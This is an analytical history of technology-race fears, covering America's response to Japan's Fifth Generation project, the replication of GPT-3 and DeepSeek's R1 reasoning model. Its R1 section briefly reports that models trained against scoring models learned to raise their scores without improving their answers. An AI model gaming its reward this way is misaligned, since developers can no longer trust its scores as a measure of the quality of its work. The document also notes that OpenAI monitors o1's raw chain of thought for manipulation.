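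Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come home convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computers and AI and were heading down the wrong path. Cooper later admitted that he nevertheless used Japan "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." So the politicians who granted the money took the threat more seriously than the officials who had asked for it.

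Most of the others seem to have believed what they said. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was alarmed enough to write to the heads of American computer companies, and Cooper's superior at the Pentagon was worried too. Many researchers were less anxious but supported the programme because it would bring new money to the field without cutting anyone's existing grant. People can use a foreign threat to raise money with very little dishonesty. The experts stood to gain from an alarm, as Wiesner's panel had, but this time an official also needed to justify a plan, and legislators did not want to be the ones who ignored a warning.

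Garvey sees more calculation in Feigenbaum's part. DARPA had cut AI funding in the 1970s after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and in Garvey's view Feigenbaum saw that a threat could win funding when promises no longer could. Feigenbaum had been a student of Simon, who had joked about what AI lost by dismissing the Soviet threat. In a speech in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum praised the Japanese project and called for more international collaboration, then came home and toured computer science departments warning of the danger. But he may have both admired and feared the project, and he paid for the tour himself, which suggests that he meant the warnings.

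He later said that the book "definitely helped sell that project". It is credible that it helped persuade Congress, but it can't have started Strategic Computing, because Kahn had written his first proposal the year before the book came out.

### The other responses

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research consortium that American companies funded themselves. William Norris, chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders together early in 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. He said that the need to cooperate came "principally from the Japanese threat". This is good evidence that Japan prompted the meeting, but Control Data made supercomputers, so MITI's other project threatened it more directly than the Fifth Generation did. Clifford also reports a suspicion that the members were banding together against IBM and AT&T as much as against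 Japan. IBM's electronics revenue nearly equalled that of the 13 early members combined.

Some American programmes that look like responses to the Fifth Generation had other origins. The Pentagon began a $320.5 million programme on very fast chips for weapons in 1979, two years before MITI's announcement. The chips Japan was already selling helped prompt that programme.

The British government funded the Alvey Programme, and the European Community launched ESPRIT, an information technology research programme. Gaines cites a British official report of 1982 as an example of Western research changing direction to match Japan's. Garvey describes something closer to an arms race, in which the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT. The American budget is doubtful as a full explanation, because the article Garvey cites for ESPRIT's budget appeared in November 1983, a month before Congress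 approved Strategic Computing, although DARPA had announced its plans in the spring. Garvey does not separate new European spending from spending on research that governments would have funded anyway, so the share that Japan caused remains unknown.

Shapiro (1992), Ishikawa (1993) and other evaluators looked back on the project as it ended. Ishikawa gave its total cost in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

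| Programme | Reported money | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, 1982–1992 | Ishikawa |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | about $1 billion over ten years | Roland and Shiman |
| MCC (American companies) | $300 million over eight years | Roland and Shiman |
| Alvey (Britain) | $500 million | Garvey |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion over five years | Garvey |

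The four Western programmes together cost about eight times as much as the Japanese one, though the comparison is inexact because they covered much besides AI and the exchange rates and years differ. Still, Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project it was meant to answer, whereas Kahn had warned that Japan would outspend the United States five to one.

### What the Japanese had built

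Seven years into the project, the Japanese team showed a machine to American scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It was about the size of two refrigerators and had 16 processors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*. The team had also built one with 64 processors but said it was too heavy to bring. An American newsletter editor said the team had originally promised 1,000. The project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected, and Fuchi said the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it.

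The Argonne scientists were nonetheless impressed. They thought the Japanese machine matched parallel hardware to logic programming better than American ones did, and one of them said the Japanese had pioneered parts of the technology. McCarthy's forecast had held up well. The engineering had largely worked, if on a smaller scale than the Japanese first promised, but the project had not produced intelligent machines.

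By the end of the project, the engineers had built several versions of the machine and an operating system for parallel computers. The 1992 evaluations should be read with care because many of the evaluators had a stake in the field. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro attended the workshop where foreign and Japanese researchers assessed the project. He compared it to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, with members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the work and ask for more. Researchers in the field had used the project to get money from Western governments, and some were now using their standing as experts to get more from Japan's.

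Another evaluator, in *Report on FGCS Project*, found that Japanese manufacturers gave the project little real support, although they supplied its staff. He expected them to draw on the project later, when they needed engineers who understood parallel machines. The staff were on loan, so they took their tacit knowledge back to those companies when they left. After the project ended, JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese body that promoted computing, planned two more years of work to spread the technology.

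In *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey objects to calling the project a failure, arguing that it was open, international and directed at public goods, and that it planned no commercial products. Americans had believed the project was meant to dominate the world economy, then judged it a failure when it did not.

He is right that conquering the computer market is the wrong test, but the project did worse on some of its own aims than his account suggests. In the early 1980s, Shapiro listed among its goals systems suited to the major computer applications of the following decade, and original research that would answer the charge that Japan only exploited foreign ideas. The project made some progress on original research but missed its goal for applications, and the manufacturers' lack of enthusiasm was a sign of that.

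### Whether the money was wasted

The money did almost nothing to prevent Japanese dominance of AI, because that danger was never close. The research it funded could still have been useful, even though the reason for funding it was mistaken. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, judges Strategic Computing's results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature.

Garvey's complaint about double standards is fair here. Few people in the West judged their own programmes as severely as they judged Japan's. In 1985 a participant at a conference on Strategic Computing called the programme "already a success" because "We've got the money."

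The way DARPA sold the programme also affected the research. Congress wanted a clear payoff, so Cooper insisted on specific military products with deadlines. One was a robot reconnaissance vehicle that would need an expert system of about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems of the day had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second. Kahn had wanted to fund promising work and see where it led, and thought it unrealistic to fix such targets in advance. People inside the programme came to see the targets as a trap, because projects used up their resources trying to meet one exact goal. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, warned in a Defense Science Board report of "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

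Brooks thought the Pentagon should encourage powerful small computers, which the market was already improving quickly. Kahn had overlooked the personal computer, and private spending on research for that market eventually far exceeded Strategic Computing's billion dollars. The American and Japanese governments had been watching each other's laboratories, while much of the progress came from companies selling computers to offices and homes.

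Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if the money had gone to networking, given that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding. That choice is easy in hindsight, but Congress was not asked to make it. Without the Japanese threat, much of the money would probably not have gone to computing research. Compared with that outcome, some of it was well spent, particularly on training students and equipping university laboratories. The rest went to AI projects that promised more than was yet possible, and by the late 1980s the boom was collapsing for much the same reason as the previous one.

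## How GPT-3 was reproduced, 2020–2022

Officials in Washington worried about the Soviet and Japanese projects before either had produced much, but GPT-3 already existed when OpenAI announced it in May 2020. It had ten times as many weights as any earlier model of its type, and nobody else had published anything comparable. OpenAI kept the weights private but explained in detail how it had built the model, so the case shows how far a capability spreads when its owner publishes the method but withholds the model.

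A language model like GPT-3 learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. People were surprised that a user could type a few examples of a task into the prompt and the model would often continue the pattern correctly, with no retraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 scored 86 per cent on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, against 68 per cent for the previous best model. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on the same test to argue that adding ever more hardware and data "is not the path forward".

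### What OpenAI published and what it kept

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives the number of layers, the learning rate and the other main settings for GPT-3 and seven smaller models. It lists the sources of the training text with the share of each, and describes the filter used to remove low-quality web pages. It also lists what each researcher did.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the engineering vaguely, in a few sentences. A model of this size doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so the developer has the difficult job of splitting it across many chips and keeping them all busy. OpenAI also kept its training code and the finished dataset private, and it sold access to the model over the internet.

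The most useful part of the paper was arguably a graph showing that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, over a far wider range of compute than anyone had tested before. A rival who trusted the curve could estimate how much better a bigger model would predict text before paying to train it.

### How long the others took

Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about 500 hours on the nine case studies in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, using public sources and conversations or emails with about 30 experts. Roughly 17 of them had worked on large language models.

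He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text one token after another, used all its weights for every token, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A standard approximation for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens give about 3.15 × 10²³, three times the threshold.

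Seven of the nine models met the definition. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese-language model from Huawei and several partners, was one of the two that didn't. It had about 200 billion weights, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, so it used roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. Anyone who counted only weights would have thought that a Chinese group had overtaken OpenAI within a year.

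Cottier found that DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Cottier also found that the first successful replication with weights that outsiders could obtain was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3.

The seven months run from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 to the end of DeepMind's training of Gopher. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would make the lag between the finished models about 14 months. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021. An outsider relying on publications would have put DeepMind 19 months behind, even though it already had the better model for the last 12 of those months. Assessors can easily make this mistake and underrate a rival.

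*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported that Gopher beat the best earlier language model on about 81 per cent of the tasks where a comparison was possible. The gains were smaller in mathematics and logical reasoning.

The case that OPT-175B replicated GPT-3 is weaker. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) built it to match GPT-3 and called it comparable in *OPT*. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design and scored within 2 per cent of the original. OPT-175B only just passed, averaging about 2 per cent lower on 14 benchmarks. It also tended to do worse than GPT-3 at learning from examples in the prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. The 23 months are therefore better read as the time to the first open model of the same size and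 roughly the same quality, and an equally good one took longer.

### What it cost

Cottier also estimated what each developer spent on compute. He was 90 per cent confident that each true figure lay within the range in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
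| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The project totals are less certain than the figures for the final runs. Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times the compute of its final run, with a wide margin of error, based on his intuition and one expert's opinion. Still, the ranges for the two totals don't overlap, so OPT-175B was the cheaper project unless his estimates are badly wrong.

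Most of the saving came from hardware. Meta used Nvidia A100s, which had 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100s OpenAI had used, and ran them at 47 per cent of that peak, against a reported 21 per cent for GPT-3. Together, these gave about 5.6 times as much useful work per chip, and in 2022 the two chips cost about the same to rent. A follower who waits two years gets the faster chips without learning anything from the leader.

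### How the capability spread

Until OPT-175B, groups that wanted a model like GPT-3 mostly built their own variant. Cottier calls this incremental research and found nine examples from before May 2022. None of the developers made the weights widely available. DeepMind was the closest follower because it had already started scaling up language models. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that this work began soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

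DeepMind needed very little that belonged to OpenAI. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher with Google's chips, their own software and their own 10.5-terabyte collection of text. They used 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had for GPT-3, but gave Gopher more weights, 280 billion. The internet company Naver announced a large Korean-language model in May 2021, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced an English one that August. The Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu followed before the end of the year.

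The next mechanism was publicity, which Cottier believes sped up GPT-3's reproduction the most. Google had the engineers, chips and data to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but it seems to have lacked the conviction that doing so was worthwhile. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources", but that she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. The most important secret was that the method worked, and OpenAI couldn't show anyone the model without revealing that.

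Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. The range is wide because nobody can observe what Google would otherwise have done. He also estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, but this is an average of three very different estimates. One method put the expected date two months after the actual one, another put it two years after, and the third, which was based on one researcher's offhand remark, put it about a year after. GPT-3 probably did come early, but the 11-month figure is uncertain.

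Open-source tools then helped groups with fewer resources. In 2019 Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for training very large language models. In 2021 its researchers and their collaborators published improved methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips, which filled much of the gap OpenAI had left. AI21 Labs, Meta and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective founded to replicate GPT-3, all built on the code. EleutherAI also published a large collection of text called the Pile. Zhang and colleagues used part of it to train OPT-175B and took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper.

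Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published piece makes the whole easier to build. He estimates that publishing a model's settings saves a replicator about 8 per cent of the compute (range 1 to 20 per cent). Having to write the training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by about two months. These figures are guesses, but the pattern is plausible, since free tools help people most when they could not easily have made their own.

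The release of weights came last. Meta let anyone download versions of OPT with up to 66 billion weights, and offered the largest version to researchers who applied. Soon afterwards BigScience, an international collaboration, released BLOOM, a model of similar size, to everybody. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could now run such a model on their own equipment, far more than had ever built one. These releases helped people well behind the frontier. They did little to change which developers led, because Google and DeepMind had better models by then and had little use for the weights.

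### Why compute was the largest obstacle

Cottier estimates that compute for a typical project of this kind cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Data cost even less than salaries. He was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model on its own in the first two years. BLOOM needed a grant of computing time worth about €3 million from French public agencies.

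EleutherAI's failed attempt to reproduce GPT-3 is the most informative. The group had no budget, and the chips Google lent it were not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, then gave the group free use of Nvidia chips. GPT-NeoX-20B, the model it trained on them, had 20 billion weights and was clearly weaker than GPT-3. Sid Black, the model's main contributor, first told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips. He later put the chance at 40 to 50 per cent, so the group might have failed even with more chips.

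The other requirement was expertise, as Meta's experience shows. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team had to take more than 100 machines out of service. At times the model's error spiked, and they had to return to a saved copy and continue with a lower learning rate. Developers usually leave such details out of their papers, but Meta published its logbook, which recorded some of this normally tacit knowledge.

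Comparing compute bills with salaries understates the value of expertise, because a skilled team needs less compute. Cottier's simple model of a project's compute budget $B$ makes this clear:

$$B = \frac{K D c\,Q}{U}$$

$Q$ is the compute used in the final run, and $c$ is the list price per unit of compute. Their product, $cQ$, was about $0.8 million for a GPT-3-sized run on A100s. $K$ is the project's total compute as a multiple of the final run, $D$ is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and $U$ is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves.

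A top laboratory with its own chips might manage $K = 2$, $D = 0.3$ and $U = 0.5$, and would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have $K = 5$, $D = 0.63$ and $U = 0.3$, and would pay about $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier thought four people with two years' experience between them could work at the second level. He acknowledged that the cost model is too simple, since a team's efficiency doesn't rise neatly with its experience. Part of the difference comes from owning chips, which has more to do with wealth than skill. Even so, a country or company short of chips can make up for some of the shortage with good engineers, and an assessor who counts only chips will miss that.

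### What delaying publication achieved

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its paper on GPT-3 for four months longer than it needed to, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Both seem to have done so partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. He believes the delays slowed diffusion significantly but doesn't say by how much. One OpenAI employee gave such delays less weight, telling the researcher Toby Shevlane that "it's months, it doesn't really count".

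OpenAI's delay in announcing GPT-3 probably helped it more than DeepMind's longer delay in announcing Gopher helped DeepMind. If Google was waiting for proof that scale worked, each month of silence could have added up to a month to OpenAI's lead over Google. The gain over DeepMind was presumably smaller, because DeepMind was already working on its own model. By the time Gopher existed, everyone knew that such a model was possible, so DeepMind was mainly hiding how well its own work was going.

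DeepMind's next publication, in March 2022, mattered more. It showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Cottier calculated from its results that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. The paper made this saving available to anyone with enough text, while DeepMind's nine months of silence about Gopher had at most delayed other developers.

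### How far the case generalises

GPT-3 may have been unusually hard to copy. Graduate students at Brown University had replicated its predecessor, GPT-2, which took about a hundredth of the compute. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, appeared in August 2022, four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Cottier pointed out that Stable Diffusion had needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, on much better chips. These comparisons support his view that compute determines how quickly models are copied, but they also mean that 23 months is not a standard interval for AI in general.

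The study also covers only models that were publicly announced. Cottier says an intelligence agency could have built one in secret without his knowing. Because OpenAI published its method, the case can't show how long a fully secret GPT-3 would have stayed ahead. Cottier guesses that without the relevant papers, another group would have found the same results in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months, but nobody can check this.

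Cottier wanted to find ways to slow diffusion, and he expected future frontier models to be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. That was reasonable if training costs kept rising, but it has not held for every advance. Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within months. A given level of ability also became cheaper to reach. In February 2023 Meta reported that a 13-billion-weight version of its new model, LLaMA, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks after training on a trillion tokens. The model was close to the size Cottier had calculated from DeepMind's results. The cost of reaching the frontier can rise while the cost of reaching last year's frontier falls, so a forecast of one is little help in predicting the other.

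### What laboratories disclose now

Cottier's forecast about publication was more accurate. In late 2022 he gave a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average become more secretive about their language models. Developers had published the model's design and details of its training in all nine of his cases. OpenAI broke with that practice in March 2023, when it omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

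Rivals still learned from that report that scaling continued to work and remained predictable, the same kind of knowledge that had motivated Google in 2020. OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores and said that it had predicted some of them from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. If a developer withholds the settings, a follower has to repeat some experiments, which would add less than a tenth to the compute bill, on Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. Withholding the design and the training method as well should cost a follower more, though he didn't estimate how much.

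Even a secretive laboratory may release some weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a description of their design. Anyone who downloads them can examine every layer and train them further. The release didn't include the training data or a record of the experiments that failed, so a rival who wants to build the next model still has to collect its own data, run its own experiments and obtain the chips.

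## Reasoning models and the reaction to DeepSeek, 2023–2025

OpenAI disclosed most of what its rivals needed to know about GPT-3, but it kept the method behind its reasoning models private. Developers train these models to work through intermediate steps before answering. Rumours about OpenAI's work on them reached the press in November 2023, and the company released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on maths and coding tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its method. A week later American technology shares fell sharply.

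### The reports about Q*

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023) linked the dismissal to a letter in which, according to two unnamed people, researchers had warned the board of an advance that could threaten humanity. One of the two said that some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star") might be a breakthrough towards AGI. The only result they described was that the model could do maths at the level of grade-school students, given vast computing resources.

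Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. The reported result was also less impressive than the headline suggested, because GPT-4 had scored 92 per cent on a standard set of grade-school maths problems eight months earlier. Reuters's source was excited about where the method might lead, but nobody outside OpenAI could judge that from the report.

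Outsiders had to guess how Q* worked, and many started from its name. A forum post, *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, mentions the theory that Q* combined Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each possible action is, with A*, which searches for the shortest path to a goal, but adds that the theory had not held up. In *The Q\*, hypothesis*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2023) guessed that the model explored several branches of reasoning while a second model scored each step.

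The idea of scoring each step was already public. Earlier in 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* that it worked significantly better than scoring only the final result. Their model solved 78 per cent of the problems in a representative sample from a difficult maths test. They also released the 800,000 human judgements used to train their scoring model.

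Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that by July 2024 Q* had become "Strawberry". A source told the agency that OpenAI guarded the details closely even from its own staff. Yet a source also compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 Stanford method in which a model generates its own training data. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, later reported that Strawberry was OpenAI's internal name for o1.

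The 2023 reports were right that OpenAI had a promising project on reasoning, but they gave no evidence that it was dangerous or that it put OpenAI far ahead. Anyone who dates OpenAI's lead from those reports has to assume that Q* in 2023 used the same method as o1, and the chain of names linking the two doesn't prove that.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI has never published o1's training method in full, so DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best guide to how reasoning models learn. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained to predict text. They gave it maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

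For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is called its advantage. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. It also limits how much a single step can change the model.

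If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce, so the starting model has to succeed at least occasionally. In September 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reported that its early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially.

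The first full-sized result was R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Although the researchers gave it no worked solutions to imitate during this training, its answers grew longer and began to include checks and new attempts at the problem. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became common after about step 8,000.

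R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning. They then trained on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. For writing and general conversation, where no program can check the answer, they used other models to score the answers. They used those scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to raise its scores without improving its answers.

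DeepSeek had also tried both of the ideas in Lambert's guess. When a second model scored each step, the model being trained learned to get high scores without reasoning well. Searching through branches of reasoning, as game-playing programs search through moves, was difficult because there were far more branches than in a board game. The researchers dropped both approaches, though they noted that others might still make them work. A rival who had acted on the best public guess about Q* in 2023 could have used a lot of compute on methods that DeepSeek found it didn't need.

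### What OpenAI revealed by releasing o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI described o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's earlier flagship, solved 9 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 45 per cent for the preview and 74 per cent for the full o1. Any paying customer could try the preview, so people outside the company did not have to rely on rumours about it.

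OpenAI also disclosed that the general idea was large-scale reinforcement learning on a "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. Two graphs showed that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Rivals could infer from them, as from the curve in the GPT-3 paper, that more compute was likely to be worth paying for.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm or the training problems. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. One reason it gave was "competitive advantage". Another was that it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which would not work if it had trained the model to make that text presentable.

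Outsiders disagreed about how the o1 model in OpenAI's announcement worked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained it on step-by-step examples written by people. Others expected some form of search. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, later argued that the launch had encouraged the search theory and that o1 simply produced one long chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer* reached the same view and pointed out that readers could reconstruct much from OpenAI's wording. In hindsight, one sentence of the announcement contained the central idea, but a rival reading it in September 2024 still had several plausible methods to choose from and had to experiment to find out which worked.

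### The groups close behind

DeepSeek had already done some of the groundwork when o1 appeared. Seven months earlier, in February 2024, it had published its group-comparison algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, it put a preview of R1 online and claimed that the model matched OpenAI's preview on AIME, but few people outside the field paid attention.

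Other groups were working along the same lines. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Tülu 3, which used a method its developers called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training* puts the team at 10 to 15 people. Lambert's *Thoughts on reasoning* described the team's techniques as very similar to those OpenAI used for fine-tuning. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, at almost the same time as R1.

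The table shows how quickly the scores converged. They come from OpenAI, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* and Clark's *Import AI 398*.

| Model | Developer | Announced | AIME 2024, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 50.0% |
| o1, December version | OpenAI | December 2024 | 79.2% |
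| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 | 77.5% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 79.8% |

A model's score on a single old exam can overstate its ability, because the problems circulate online. The 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek released R1. On that exam, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent. So R1 was probably only slightly behind o1 on unfamiliar maths.

Every model in the table except OpenAI's own appeared after o1-preview, so these were not fully independent discoveries. But the ingredients were public before o1, and several teams built working models from them within months of learning that someone had succeeded. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, concluded that good ideas are everywhere and that competition will be unusually strong for a while after a new approach appears.

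DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and related work for R1 took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training the base model. This suggests that anyone who already had a strong base model could build a reasoning model with little extra compute. That would no longer be true once the leaders scaled up reinforcement learning as well.

### The reaction in January 2025

On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. The Nasdaq index fell 3 per cent. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

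The timing is odd, because investors learned very little that day. DeepSeek had published the low training cost of its base model in December and R1 itself a week before the fall. DeepSeek had since gained publicity as its app climbed to the top of the American download charts.

Investors reasoned that if a good model could be trained this cheaply, AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. They overlooked how much computing it takes to run a reasoning model. On a set of competition problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 711. A company that trains its model cheaply may still need a lot of hardware to serve its customers. Nvidia's shares were back above their earlier level by the summer.

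Andreessen's Sputnik comparison also fits poorly. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States had launched any, whereas R1 matched an American product already on sale. OpenAI had also announced a better model, o3, in December 2024, though it had not yet released it. Still, the comparison reflected real surprise. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. That estimate proved far too high, at least for models.

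In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report calling DeepSeek a threat to national security. The committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied from American models, and said the company might have used export-controlled chips. It also asked Nvidia for information about its sales in Asia. Several states banned DeepSeek from government devices.

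It is harder to tell what else DeepSeek changed. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that fear of losing a race with China became a standard argument against regulating AI. He cites Vice President Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May but which never became law. Both came after R1 and may owe something to it. But Trump signed his order to remove barriers to "American leadership" in AI on 23 January, four days before the shares fell. As with Kahn's budget in 1982, officials had chosen the policy before the foreign rival became the best argument for it.

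### What DeepSeek spent

Many people believed that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. The number came from the December report on DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was based. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.58 million. The report stated that this figure covered the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

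For R1 itself, DeepSeek gave a figure only in September 2025:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some headlines then made the same mistake with the smaller number. Training V3 and R1 together comes to about $5.9 million, but that is still only the price of renting chips for the successful runs. It excludes the experiments on small models, the attempts at step-by-step scoring and tree search, and the preparatory work that DeepSeek did on Nvidia's A100 chips.

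Even so, the figure is believable for what it covers, and a reader can check it roughly. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation that Cottier used for GPT-3 gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about ten times as many as GPT-3. Spread over 2.788 million hours, this comes to roughly 330 trillion operations a second on each chip, or a third of the H800's peak speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic. Meta had reached 47 per cent of peak on older chips with OPT-175B. DeepSeek did much of the work in a less precise 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so it had plenty of room to hit its stated time.

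### Four explanations for R1

Even if the declared run needed no hidden chips, it was unclear how many DeepSeek owned. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, said without giving evidence that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which the United States did not allow it to buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought they were a mixture and that many were versions Nvidia had designed to be legal for sale in China. Neither figure came from an audit. A large stock would help explain how DeepSeek could run so many failed experiments, though not how R1 worked, and it would make the company's total spending much higher than $6 million.

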